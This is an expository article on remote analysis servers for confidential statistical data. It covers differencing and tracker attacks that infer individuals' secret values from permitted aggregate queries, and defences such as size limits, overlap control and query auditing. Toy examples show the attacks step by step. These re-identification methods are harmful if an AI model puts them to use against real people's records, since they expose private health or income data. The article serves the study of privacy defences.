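# Attacks on remote analysis servers, and defences that restrict or perturb queries

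## Servers that answer questions about data they do not release

A remote analysis server holds confidential records, runs statistical analyses on them at a user's request, and returns only the results. Statisticians call such records microdata, with one row for each person or firm and columns for things like age, income or diagnosis. Statistical agencies in Australia and Norway run such servers for census and register data. Because every answer depends on the records, a user who chooses queries carefully can still combine several permitted answers to work out a fact the server is meant to hide. Statisticians have studied such attacks, and defences against them, since at least the 1980s. The problem has since reappeared with machine-learning models, whose owners answer outsiders' queries while keeping the model's parameters secret.

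### Why agencies built them

A statistical agency has two competing duties. In Australia, the Census and Statistics Act 1905 requires the national Statistician to publish results, but forbids publishing them in a way likely to identify a particular person or organisation (quoted in O'Keefe, Gould and Churches, 2014, *Comparison of Two Remote Access Systems Recently Developed and Implemented in Australia*).

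Releasing microdata with the names removed gives researchers data but often fails to protect confidentiality. Gomatam, Karr and colleagues (2004), in *Data Dissemination and Disclosure Limitation in a World Without Microdata*, cite Latanya Sweeney's 1997 finding that birth date and nine-digit ZIP code were enough to identify 97% of the records in a medical database for Cambridge, Massachusetts, by matching them to a voter list. Agencies can swap values between records, coarsen them or add noise before release, but these changes make the data less useful for research. Gomatam and colleagues expected that agencies might soon be unable, unwilling or legally forbidden to release any genuine microdata. They saw three substitutes, which were summary tables, simulated ("synthetic") records, and a server that runs analyses on the real records and returns the output. However, Shlomo (2018), in *Statistical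 Disclosure Limitation*, describes agencies that still license survey microdata to researchers.

The other pressure was the labour of checking researchers' work. Many agencies let approved researchers work on detailed records in a secure room, where staff check everything that leaves. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a chapter of a European handbook on disclosure control, reports that researchers found travelling to the room a serious problem even in a country as small as the Netherlands. In a later arrangement called remote execution, researchers send in a script, and staff check the script and then its output. Most scripts in a research project are drafts, and the agency cannot tell in advance which will matter, so it has to check them all. O'Keefe (2012), in *Confidentialising Exploratory Data Analysis Output in Remote Analysis*, reports that by December 2009 the Australian Bureau of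 Statistics feared it could not keep up with demand and was planning a system that would protect outputs automatically.

Automated servers are appealing largely because nobody has to read each answer before it goes out. The lack of review also helps an attacker, who can send a long series of odd questions without a human checker wondering what they are for.

### What a user can do with one

The Australian bureau released Census TableBuilder in August 2009 (Marley and Leaver, 2011, *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables*). A registered user picks variables from menus and downloads a table of counts. The bureau's companion system, DataAnalyser, adds data transformations, summary tables and several kinds of regression, which fit a formula to predict one variable from others.

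Norway's microdata.no gives its users more freedom. They write scripts that select variables, filter people, create new variables, and tabulate or fit regressions. According to OsloMet, a university in Oslo, the platform covered 10,215,453 people at its launch in May 2018, and the data were unmodified except that direct identifiers had been removed. Schnelle, Gløersen and Sjøberg (2026), in *Microdata.no*, count more than 700 variables and close to 80 subscribing institutions that give over 700 employees and 200 students access. Once an employer has signed the contract, its staff can analyse anything on the platform without a further application.

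Schnelle and colleagues also list, among the platform's capabilities, that users cannot manipulate the tool to reveal confidential information. However, Klungre (2025), their colleague at Statistics Norway, accepts in *Output SDC Measures and User Behaviour Detection in microdata.no* that a user could still infer what the hidden records contain by running queries in sequence and combining the outputs. The platform therefore also protects its outputs and scans users' scripts for signs of misuse.

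### A formal description

Gomatam and colleagues gave the standard vocabulary for such systems. Let *D* be the microdata. A user submits a query asking for some function of the data, *F*(*D*), which might be a table, a mean or a fitted regression. The server returns *F*(*D*) or refuses. (It could also offer a different analysis in place of the one requested.) Four further pieces complete the description:

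- The **query space** is the set of all queries that the server can process.
- The **answer space** is the subset of those queries that it answers. A request for *D* itself is never in it.
- The **disclosure risk** *R*(*Q*₁, …, *Q*ₘ) is a number attached to answering the whole set of queries *Q*₁ to *Q*ₘ.
- The **data utility** *U*(*Q*₁, …, *Q*ₘ) is a number for how useful the same set of answers is.

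Risk is defined for a set of queries as a whole, which matters because two answers that are harmless on their own can together expose someone. A server that scores each query separately and adds up the scores misses this risk.

The agency running a static server decides in advance which answers it will release. It can choose the set of answers with the highest utility whose risk stays under a cap, or it can discard every set that another beats on both risk and utility and choose among the rest. A dynamic server decides whether to answer each query as it arrives, based on those it has already answered. Each answer makes some later queries unanswerable, until the server can answer nothing new. One group of users could therefore, by asking first, block the queries that everyone else wants answered. In 2004, Gomatam and colleagues considered it an open question whether dynamic servers were possible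 at all.

TableBuilder responds to live requests, but Shlomo points out that its operators can in essence know every possible table and cell in advance, which puts it closer to the static type. Speed of reply therefore does not separate the two types.

Servers are also classified by what they return. In a table server, *D* is one very large table of counts or sums, and users request smaller tables made by summing over some of its variables. These requests are nested. For example, a table by age and sex already contains the table by age. A model server fits a statistical model and returns at least the estimated coefficients, their covariances (which express how uncertain the estimates are) and an overall measure of fit. Model servers have their own risks, since a user may be able to choose a regression that singles out one record.

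To demonstrate the framework, Gomatam and colleagues simulated a model server with 200 records, one sensitive variable and nine possible predictors. Nine predictors allow 2⁹ = 512 regressions of the sensitive variable and so 2⁵¹² possible answer spaces, far too many to search. They considered only answer spaces defined by a list of predictors that may not appear in a regression with the sensitive variable, and scored 510 of them. Utility was the share of the sensitive variable's variation that the permitted predictors explained. One risk measure rose as the prediction error fell for the protected records, the 5% with the highest sensitive values. In a data set where three predictors were strongly related to the sensitive variable and to each other, the agency wanted to stop intruders from predicting the protected values to within 5% on average. The best release that met this requirement banned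 one of the three strong predictors and allowed the other eight predictors.

That result is encouraging for one simulated data set, but the two scales measure nearly the same thing. A regression that predicts well is useful to researchers and intruders for the same reason, as Gomatam and colleagues admit. The framework still gives an agency a way to record how much risk it is accepting.

### What counts as a disclosure

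Identity disclosure happens when someone links a record to the person or firm it describes. Attribute disclosure happens when someone learns the value of a sensitive attribute, such as an income or a diagnosis. The two often happen together, but attribute disclosure can also happen alone. For example, if every person in a small group has the same diagnosis, a table can reveal it without anyone matching a record to a name.

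Inferential disclosure is harder to define. Gomatam and colleagues use the term for a threat that comes from statistical patterns in the whole database. Suppose spending on car travel predicts medical spending well, as it might in a rural area where patients drive a long way to hospital. Anyone who knows the pattern and a person's travel costs can then estimate that person's medical costs. Shlomo uses the term more broadly, for learning new attributes with high confidence by any route, including by subtracting one census table from another.

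Shlomo counts a very accurate regression as a possible disclosure even for people who are not in the data, since it could harm them too. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, refuse to call this an attack. A study that links smoking to cancer reveals something about every known smoker, but it would have revealed the same thing without any one smoker's data, and the purpose of the research is to find such facts. Their position seems better for judging a server, because a server that concealed every pattern in its data would have no purpose. An agency may still have good reasons to keep a particular relationship confidential. The clearest failures, however, occur when the answers expose a particular person's value in the data that no general pattern would have supplied.

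### The attacker's position

The attacker in this literature is a legitimate user with an ordinary account. A glossary in Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* defines a data intruder as a data user who tries to disclose information about someone in the population. The Australian Bureau of Statistics makes each TableBuilder user register individually and forbids sharing passwords, so if it detects a breach, it can identify the user responsible and may revoke their access.

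A virtual data centre is a secure research environment where an approved researcher logs in remotely and can view every record. O'Keefe, Westcott and colleagues (2013), in *Protecting confidentiality in statistical analysis outputs from a virtual data centre*, assume that this researcher keeps to the agreement, so they do not consider hostile tactics such as "massively repeated regressions", which the designer of a remote analysis server must take into account.

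Designers also usually assume that the attacker has unlimited patience. A script can send queries all night with little effort, and a designer who assumed a less patient attacker would have no good way to decide how many queries to expect. The assumption is unrealistic if taken literally, since microdata.no, for example, logs what its users do and looks for suspicious patterns. Attackers may work together, so Dwork and colleagues treat a group of colluding users as a single user who has seen all the answers.

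Finally, the attacker already has some background knowledge. A colleague or relative, for example, may know that a certain person is in the data, along with that person's age, job and address. Gomatam and colleagues note that nobody will have such detailed knowledge for some databases, but they think it prudent to assume that intruders do, given how much personal data is public. The attacker cannot see the records or the sensitive column.

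### Queries as equations

For example, a server might hold a record for each of a firm's eight employees, giving their department, their sex and a secret bit that is 1 if they have a certain medical condition and 0 if they do not.

| Row | Department | Sex | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal | Woman | 1 |
| 2 | Legal | Man | 0 |
| 3 | Legal | Man | 1 |
| 4 | Sales | Woman | 0 |
| 5 | Sales | Woman | 1 |
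| 6 | Sales | Woman | 0 |
| 7 | Sales | Man | 1 |
| 8 | Sales | Man | 0 |

The attacker works at the firm and knows the first three columns. Write the secret column as *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*₈). Now the attacker asks how many women have the condition. The records that satisfy the condition in a query are its query set, here rows 1, 4, 5 and 6. Put a one in each of those positions and a zero everywhere else, multiply by the secret column position by position, and add up:

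(1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) · (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2

The attacker chose the first list and receives the answer, 2, but does not know the second list. The answer therefore gives the attacker an equation, *s*₁ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ + *s*₆ = 2. A question about the Legal department gives *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 2, and a question about the whole firm gives *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₈ = 4.

None of these answers includes a name, but together they rule out most of the possible columns. Eight bits can form 256 different columns. The first equation leaves 96 of them, the second leaves 36 and the third leaves 15. In 12 of those 15, *s*₁ is 1. If all 256 columns seemed equally likely at the start, three questions that look like ordinary personnel statistics have raised the attacker's estimate of the chance that the woman in Legal has the condition from 50% to 80%.

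Larger cases have the same form. If the lists of zeros and ones are the rows of a matrix *B*, one row per query, and *s* is the secret column, the exact answers are the product *Bs*. If the secret column holds salaries, the same lists produce sums of salaries. If the server adds an error to each answer, the attacker receives *Bs* + *e*, where *e* is unknown, and has to solve a noisy system of equations. Dwork and colleagues show that an attacker can derive linear equations in the secret column even from the coefficients of a logistic regression, a model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

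According to *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023), agencies' older risk assessments mainly covered simple subtraction between tables and links between released records and outside files. They did not account for the possibility that enough aggregate statistics can be equivalent to the microdata.

### Differential privacy and the two families of defence

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a randomised procedure *M* that produces answers. Take any two databases *a* and *a*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs. Then *M* is ε-differentially private if

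Pr[*M*(*a*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*a*′) ∈ *S*].

With ε = 0.1, the factor *e*^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the database. It does not prevent an attacker from learning facts about the population, such as that smoking causes cancer.

A remote analysis server can be defended in two main ways. It can refuse queries, either under a fixed rule or after checking each new query against those it has already answered. It can also perturb its answers, returning them with some random error while leaving the stored data unchanged. Real systems combine the two. DataAnalyser, as O'Keefe, Gould and Churches describe it, rejects a regression that rests on too few records and perturbs the counts it releases.

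## Isolating one person by subtracting permitted tables

The simplest refusal rule depends only on the size of the query set. A server holding *n* records answers a query when at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* records satisfy the condition, and refuses all other queries. The agency chooses *k*.

The lower limit stops the most direct attack. In the eight-person firm, only one woman works in Legal, so the number of women in Legal with the condition equals her secret bit. Agencies have had this problem with printed tables. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, quote an account of a statistical list that the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association in 1963. It covered 188 doctors in Illinois, split by so many categories, specialties and areas that a reader could identify individual doctors.

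The upper limit exists because a very large query set leaves out a very small one. Without it, a user could ask how many people in the whole firm have the condition (4), then ask the same about everyone except women in Legal (3), and subtract.

With *n* = 8 and *k* = 2, the server answers queries that cover two to six people. That minimum is weak protection even without subtracting tables. Two men work in Sales, and one of them has the condition. Either man can ask how many men in Sales have it, subtract his own bit and learn his colleague's.

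### Padding a small query set

The attacker wants to learn the bit of the only woman in Legal. The server refuses the query "women in Legal" because it covers only one record. It answers queries for the whole Legal department, which has three people and a total of 2, and for the two men in Legal, whose total is 1. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the woman's bit, 2 − 1 = 1.

This is a differencing attack, in which the attacker subtracts one permitted answer from another whose query set differs by one or a few records. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) explains that the attacker pads the forbidden query set with enough other people to make it permissible, then subtracts those people's contribution. The condition that describes the padding, here "men in Legal", is called a tracker.

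Jan Schlörer, a researcher at the University of Ulm, had first shown how to do this with counts. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, extended the method to sums and other statistics. Write *q*(*X*) for the server's answer about the records that satisfy condition *X*. Suppose the attacker knows that condition *C* picks out one person, and can split it into two parts, so that *C* means "*A* and *B*". The individual tracker is *T* = "*A* and not *B*", and

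*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

In the example, *A* is "works in Legal" and *B* is "is a woman". Subtracting the head counts in the same way (3 − 2 = 1) confirms that she is the only woman in Legal.

A server that returns only head counts is also vulnerable if it lets users filter by the sensitive column. The attacker asks how many people in Legal are men or have the condition. The answer is 3. Legal has two men, so the third person must be the woman, and she must have the condition. Finding a salary this way is slow because the attacker has to guess one figure at a time, whereas subtracting two sums gives the salary at once. In Denning and colleagues' example database of 12 people at a university, the women earn $90,000 in total. Without the only female computer science professor, they earn $75,000, so she earns $15,000.

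Some servers replace a small count with zero instead of refusing the query. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, point out that an attacker can get around this too by subtracting one larger count from another, as long as both are above the threshold. Large permitted answers give little protection either. Wu (2021), in *Reconstruction Attacks*, gives the example of an employer who asks its health insurer how many employees with a stigmatising condition joined before a certain date, then asks again with the date moved by one day. If the answers are 417 and 418 and only one person started on that day, the employer knows that person has the condition.

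### One tracker for the whole database

An individual tracker has to be built afresh for each target. Denning and colleagues showed that an attacker can usually find one condition that works for everyone. A general tracker is any condition *T* that at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* records satisfy. For a query set *C* that is too small for the server to answer,

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*).

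Every record satisfies exactly one of *T* and "not *T*". The first two queries together therefore count each record in *C* twice and every other record once. The last two count every record once, so subtracting them leaves only the records in *C*. The size condition ensures that the server answers all four queries. *C* has fewer than *k* records, so adding it to a set of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records cannot raise the total above *n* − *k*.

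With *n* = 8 and *k* = 2, a general tracker must cover exactly four people. Four employees are women, so "is a woman" qualifies. Taking *C* as "women in Legal" again, the attacker asks four questions:

| Query | Rows covered | Number of people | Total with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* or *T*: all women | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| *C* or not *T*: women in Legal, and all men | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 5 | 3 |
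| *T*: all women | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| not *T*: all men | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |

The result is 2 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 1, as before. (The first and third queries coincide here because the target is herself a woman. For a male target the second and fourth would coincide.)

The totals for *T* and "not *T*" are the same whoever the target is, so each further small query set costs only two more queries. A similar formula recovers answers that the server refuses because the query set is too large:

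*q*(*C*) = 2[*q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*)] − *q*(not *C* or *T*) − *q*(not *C* or not *T*).

For "everyone except women in Legal", this gives 2 × 4 − 2 − 3 = 3. An attacker with one general tracker can therefore get every answer the size rule was meant to withhold.

### How easily an attacker finds one

A general tracker needs no knowledge of anyone in the database. If a server holds 1,000 records and *k* is 10, any condition that 20 to 980 people meet will work, and "is a woman" will usually be one. Denning and colleagues report Schlörer's calculation that when every value of an attribute is equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are general trackers. An attacker can then find one by guessing. Values in real databases are not so evenly spread, and in 1979 nobody had made a definitive study of such databases.

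Denning and colleagues also proved that a general tracker must exist if *n* is at least 4*k* and the attributes divide the records into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable groups. With fewer groups, there may be no tracker. For example, if eight people are in groups of 1, 1, 1 and 5, no combination of groups adds up to four. The eight-person firm has groups of 1, 2, 3 and 2, which is one group fewer than the proof requires for *k* = 2, but it still has a tracker. More varied records make a tracker more likely and the database more interesting to researchers.

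Individual trackers take a little more work. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 random records from a medical database. An attacker who knows ten characteristics of a target has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide them into *A* and *B*, and a script could try them all in an evening.

An agency might respond by raising *k*, since no general tracker can exist once *k* exceeds *n*/4. In the eight-person firm, *k* = 3 is enough. The server then answers only queries covering three to five people, so it refuses "men in Legal", which covers two. But the attacker can add the two men in Sales to both sides of the original subtraction. Legal plus the men in Sales makes five people with a total of 3, and all the men make four people with a total of 2. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the woman's bit again.

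Raising *k* to 4 stops the attack, but if conditions can mention only department and sex, the server will answer only two questions, one about all women and one about all men.

Larger databases are no safer. Denning and colleagues describe a "double tracker", a pair of conditions that lets an attacker recover any refused answer in at most seven queries, for values of *k* up to *n*/3. They had no general method for larger *k*, but in their experience an attacker could almost always find something that worked for a particular target. They concluded that severe size limits spoil a database for research without securing it, and I see no way to avoid this with the size rule alone.

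A server could also check which other query sets a user might derive from the one requested, as in a proposal by Friedman and Hoffman that Denning and Schlörer discuss. When a user asks about men in Legal, the server refuses because the answer would also reveal information about women in Legal. If users can write any condition, though, the server has to check every cell of the table formed by the condition's attributes, and refuse the whole table if one cell is too small. If Legal had only one woman, nobody could get the department-by-sex table. If conditions can use only "and", the server has fewer cells to check and can release part of such a table. Denning and Schlörer say that this usually keeps the small cells secure, but not always.

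### Limiting the overlap between query sets

Two of the three people in Legal are also in "men in Legal", and trackers generally depend on overlaps like this. A server could therefore refuse any query whose query set shares more than *r* records with that of any earlier query.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much this slows an attacker down. In their model every query asks for the sum of exactly *k* records, no two queries share more than *r* records, and the attacker already knows ℓ of the values. To learn one more value, the attacker needs at least

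1 + (*k* − ℓ − 1)/*r*

queries. The proof is a counting argument. To isolate one unknown value, the attacker has to make all the other unknown values cancel, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query brings in *k* records. Apart from the target and the ℓ known values, each of them must turn up again later, and each later query can repeat at most *r* of them.

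If *k* = 100, an attacker who knows nothing in advance needs at least 11 queries when *r* = 10 and at least 100 when *r* = 1. Adam and Wortmann judge that for typical values this bound does not hinder attackers in practice, which seems right for an attacker with a script. A real attack may need more queries than the minimum, but for *r* = 1 Dobkin and colleagues give a method that needs only 2*k* − 1 queries if the database has at least *k*² − *k* + 1 records.

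The method is easy to follow with *k* = 3. Suppose the server lets users choose any three rows of the eight-person table, and the target is row 1. The attacker arranges six other rows in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
| Row 5 | Row 6 | Row 7 |

Two queries each sum one horizontal line of the grid, and they return 1 and 2. Three more queries each sum one vertical pair plus row 1, and each returns 2. No two of the five queries share more than one record. The horizontal queries total 3 and the vertical ones total 6. Both totals include the whole grid once, but the vertical total also includes row 1 three times. The difference of 3 is therefore three times the secret bit, so the bit is 1.

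For this attack to work, the attacker must be able to query arbitrary sets of people, which is not possible using department and sex alone. Dobkin and colleagues also proved that some databases are too small for any attack to work under their rules. With *k* = 100, *r* = 1 and an attacker who has no prior knowledge, a database of fewer than 5,050 records is safe from exact disclosure however many queries the attacker sends. They took this as evidence that limits on overlap and on the number of queries can protect a database.

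That protection also blocks many questions from honest users. Suppose the eight-person firm's server sets *r* = 1 and has answered questions about Legal and about women. It must then refuse a question about men, who share two records with Legal, and a question about Sales, which shares three with women. Adam and Wortmann note that a hospital's server could not release figures both for all patients and for those who had a particular treatment. Denning and Schlörer conclude that overlap control makes a database useless for statistical studies, since most studies compare a group with its own subgroups.

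The server also has to record each user's queries and compare every new query with those already recorded. Keeping a separate record for each user lets colluders divide an attack between them, but pooling the records again lets early users block later ones. Comparing queries in pairs can still miss what many answers reveal together, so later designs check the full history jointly.

### Different tools, boundaries and dates

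The two answers in a subtraction can come from different servers. Suppose two table builders run on the same health records, one with an age band of 16–24 and the other with a band of 16–25. For one district, the first reports 41 people, 7 with diabetes, and the second reports 42 people, 8 with diabetes. Subtracting the first answer from the second shows that the district's only 25-year-old has diabetes. Both answers meet the tools' minimum sizes, and neither tool has a record of what the other released.

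Dobkin and colleagues give an example in which no single subtraction is enough. Nine political donors each belong to one of three industries, three parties or political leanings, three regions and three levels of favour with the administration. The database releases only the total donated in each category, which makes 12 totals, each covering three donors. Solving these totals as simultaneous equations gives the amount each donor gave, including the first donor's $60,000.

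The same problem arises when a statistical agency publishes figures for two sets of geographic areas whose boundaries cross. If a postal district contains all of a census area plus one extra house, subtracting the census area's table from the district's gives a table for that house. Steel and Sperling (2001), in a paper for the US Census Bureau, link the risk to detailed data for small areas that do not nest, such as census tracts and ZIP codes, and to the spread of mapping software. Young (2008), in *Methods of Geographical Perturbation for Disclosure Control*, warns that letting census users draw their own small areas can lead to disclosure by differencing.

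British statistical agencies responded by publishing counts only for areas made up of whole "output areas", the smallest units in the census. Any subtraction then leaves one or more whole output areas. But the Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency wanted to publish the 2001 Census for both output areas and grid squares, and a square grid cuts across output areas. According to a University of Leeds project page, researchers overlaid the two sets of boundaries and identified the leftover zones, which they called inner and outer haloes, for which a user could work out figures by subtraction. In their project for the agency, they used these methods to design grids that would be safe to publish alongside the output areas.

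Nesting can protect other kinds of data too. A server can divide its records into fixed blocks of at least two people and answer only queries that cover whole blocks. Denning and colleagues observe that even clever querying can then isolate a block but never a single record. In the eight-person firm, the server could treat Legal as one block, the women in Sales as another and the men in Sales as a third. It could no longer report how many women in the firm have the condition, because that query would cover only part of the Legal block. Denning and Schlörer thought this approach was highly secure but doubted it was practical, because it rules out so many ordinary totals.

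An attacker can also subtract tables produced at different times. If the firm hires a ninth employee and the number with the condition rises from 4 to 5, anyone who saw both figures knows the newcomer has it. Adam and Wortmann warn that frequent new versions of a database may let attackers exploit the differences in ways that are hard to foresee. Denning and Schlörer, however, thought an agency could probably ignore changes to the data if statistical users could not make those changes themselves. That seems too optimistic, since the attacker in this example only has to know when the newcomer started.

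One remedy is to hold back each change until the server can process it together with another. This can still reveal who has the condition, because if two newcomers are added together and the total rises by two, both have it. Small random errors in the published totals would make such a rise harder to interpret, and the Australian TableBuilder relies on such errors.

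## Refusing queries after checking the history

In query auditing, the server checks before answering each query whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier answers, would reveal something it has to hide. If it would, the server refuses. Otherwise it returns the exact answer.

### A test for exact sums

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, developed a way to check the query history on servers that return sums. Their scheme, Audit Expert, stores the answered queries as a matrix of zeros and ones, with one row per query. *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) describes the test the server applies to these rows.

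A user who has several answers can add them, subtract them and multiply them by constants, and so can work out the answer to any query whose row is a linear combination of the earlier rows. These combinations make up the row space of the matrix. The user can work out record *i*'s secret value if and only if the row space contains the unit vector for *i*, which has a one in position *i* and zeros everywhere else. So the server provisionally adds the new query's row to the matrix, and refuses the query if the row space then contains any unit vector.

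The server can quickly check whether the row space contains a unit vector by using Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations. The server simplifies the matrix until each row starts with a one in a column where all the other rows have a zero. Any unit vector in the row space is then one of the rows.

Here is the test on the eight-person firm, with the queries arriving in this order:

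| Query | Row | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Answers 2 |
| Women | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | Answers 2 |
| Whole firm | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Answers 4 |
| Men | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | Answers 2 |
| Men in Legal | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Refuses |
| Men in Sales | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | Refuses |

The server can safely answer the question about men because the user could already work out the answer by subtracting the women's total from the firm's total. It refuses "men in Legal" because subtracting that total from the Legal total would reveal the value for the only woman in Legal.

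A check on pairs of queries would miss the danger in "men in Sales". The two men in Sales have no overlap with Legal or with the women, and they are a small part of the whole firm, so no single subtraction isolates anyone. But the user could take the firm's total and subtract both the Legal total and the women's total. This leaves the men in Sales counted once and the woman in Legal subtracted once, while everyone else cancels out. The result is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. If the server then returned a count of 1 for men in Sales with the condition, the user could subtract 0 from 1 and learn that the woman in Legal has it too.

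Department and sex divide the firm into four groups, which a user can combine into 15 query sets. After the first three answers, the server will only ever answer queries on five of them (Legal, Sales, women, men and the whole firm). Gomatam and colleagues call this a terminal state, in which the server can give only answers that users could already compute.

### Why yes-or-no data are harder

If a record's unit vector is not in the row space, and its secret value could be any real number, the answers do not narrow down that value at all. This guarantee fails if the user knows that the values are bounded. The simplest case is a count of zero, which shows that nobody in the query set has the condition.

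Less obvious cases need several answers. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives three sums that are safe for real numbers but determine every value when the values are bits. They fit four rows of the firm's table, if users can choose any rows they like:

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₄ = 1

*s*₃ + *s*₄ = 1

*s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1

The last two equations imply that *s*₂ and *s*₄ are equal. If both were 1, the first sum would be at least 2, so both are 0, and *s*₁ and *s*₃ are therefore 1. With real numbers, *s*₂ could take any value and would determine the other three, so the row-space test allows all three answers.

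A server that holds bits has to check whether any person's bit is the same in every column of zeros and ones that fits the answers. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that this problem is coNP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would show that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a short proof that it is hard to decide whether one particular bit is fixed. The proof starts with a list of equations, each requiring exactly one of three bits to be 1. Deciding whether any column of bits satisfies the whole list is a well-known hard problem. The proof then adds a bit *v* that appears in none of the equations. If the equations have a solution, *v* can be 0 or 1. If they have no solution, *v* counts as fixed, because no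 two solutions give it different values. Any method for deciding whether *v* is fixed can therefore solve the hard problem.

This proof uses contradictory answers, which a truthful server never gives, but the problem stays hard without them. Jonsson and Krokhin show that sums of this kind can express any condition on bits, so each equation can become "either *v* is 1 or the original equation holds". The new list always has solutions with *v* = 1, but it has one with *v* = 0 only if the original equations have a solution.

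The result concerns the worst case. For eight people, a server can list all 256 possible columns. For larger databases, Kleinberg and colleagues offered a quick test, which Shmatikov also describes, that errs towards refusing. Suppose two people have opposite bits and appear in exactly the same answered queries. Swapping their bits would leave every answer unchanged, so nobody can tell from the answers which of them has the condition. If everyone has such a partner, the answers do not determine anyone's bit.

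In the eight-person firm, this test lets the server answer a question about Legal, because the department and the rest of the firm each contain both a one and a zero. If the next question is about women, the woman in Legal is the only person in both query sets. A group of one can't contain both a one and a zero, so the server refuses. The refusal is unnecessary, because the answer about women would not have changed her chance of having the condition, which was already two in three after the Legal answer (if all columns were equally likely at the start).

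### Values the user can almost work out

Both tests detect only values that a user can determine exactly. For example, the row-space test allows all of the first three questions in the table above, even though they raised the estimate for the woman in Legal from 50% to 80%.

The same problem arises with salaries. Suppose a user knows that everyone at a firm earns at least $40,000, and the server reports that three employees earn $121,000 in total. No unit vector is in the row space, but each of the three must earn between $40,000 and $41,000.

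A stricter server could refuse any answer that would narrow someone's salary to a range smaller than a set minimum. To check this, it has to find the lowest and highest salary that the answers allow for each person. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* treats this as a linear programming problem, and reports that earlier methods took too much time and memory for general queries.

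Jonsson and Krokhin consider a similar rule for data with a limited number of possible values, under which the server refuses if the answers narrow someone's value to *K* possibilities or fewer. For some types of query, the server can check this rule quickly, but checking the stricter rule with *K* + 1 in place of *K* is coNP-complete.

### Refusals that give away the answer

The checks described so far don't account for what users might infer from refusals. This is harmless in offline auditing, where someone reviews a list of answers after they have been given. An online auditor decides whether to answer each query as it arrives, and the user may be able to work out why it refused.

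Suppose a server returns maximums instead of sums, and has reported that the highest of three salaries *a*, *b* and *c* is 9 (in tens of thousands of dollars). The user then asks for the highest of *a* and *b*. If the true answer is 9, the server can give it safely, since *c* could be anything up to 9. If the true answer is lower, *c* must be 9. A server that checks the true answer and refuses only when it would reveal a salary will refuse only in the second case, so the user can infer from the refusal that *c* = 9.

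Shmatikov's slides include two more examples, from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In one, a server has revealed that three numbers add up to 15, and it refuses to reveal the largest. If the largest were more than 5, the user could not tell which of the three it was, so the answer would be safe. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5, and so learns the whole database.

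The other example combines a refusal with a later answer. The numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the server refuses any answer that would confine one of them to a range of one unit. It refuses to give *d*₁ + *d*₂, so the user infers that both numbers are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The server then answers that *d*₂ + *d*₃ = 50. This is the only answered query in the server's record, and it looks harmless. But it rules out the higher range for *d*₂, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are between 0 and 1, and *d*₃ is between 49 and 50.

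The row-space test does not have this weakness. It uses only the lists of who was in each query set, which the user already has, so the user could run the same test and predict every refusal. But the quick test for bits depends on the secret column. Suppose a user asks first about the whole firm and then about the two men in Sales. If the test refuses the second query, the two men must have the same bit, or everyone else must, since otherwise everyone would have had a partner.

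### Simulatable auditing

In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) made the property that protects the row-space test a general requirement. An auditor is simulatable if another program could make the same decisions using only the past queries, the past answers and the new query. The user therefore learns nothing new about the data from a refusal.

To meet this requirement, the server must decide whether to refuse a query without looking at the true answer. It considers every database that fits the answers it has already given, and the answer each one would produce for the new query. If any of these possible answers would reveal a protected value, the server refuses.

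In the salary example, the highest of *a* and *b* could be 9, which is safe to disclose, or less than 9, which would reveal *c*. Because one possible answer would reveal *c*, the server refuses whatever the true answer is. The user already knew it would refuse, so the refusal tells them nothing about *c*.

The drawback is that the server also refuses when the true answer is harmless. If each of the three people is equally likely to be the highest earner, then two times in three the highest salary belongs to *a* or *b*, and the server could have answered without revealing anyone's exact salary.

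Simulatable servers have to refuse far more queries on yes-or-no data. Any count could be zero or equal the number of people in the query set, and either result would reveal everyone's bit. A simulatable server that rules out every possible exact disclosure therefore has to refuse even the first question about how many people in the firm have the condition. Shmatikov takes this problem as a reason for an auditor to look at the actual values, but the auditor's refusals would then leak information again.

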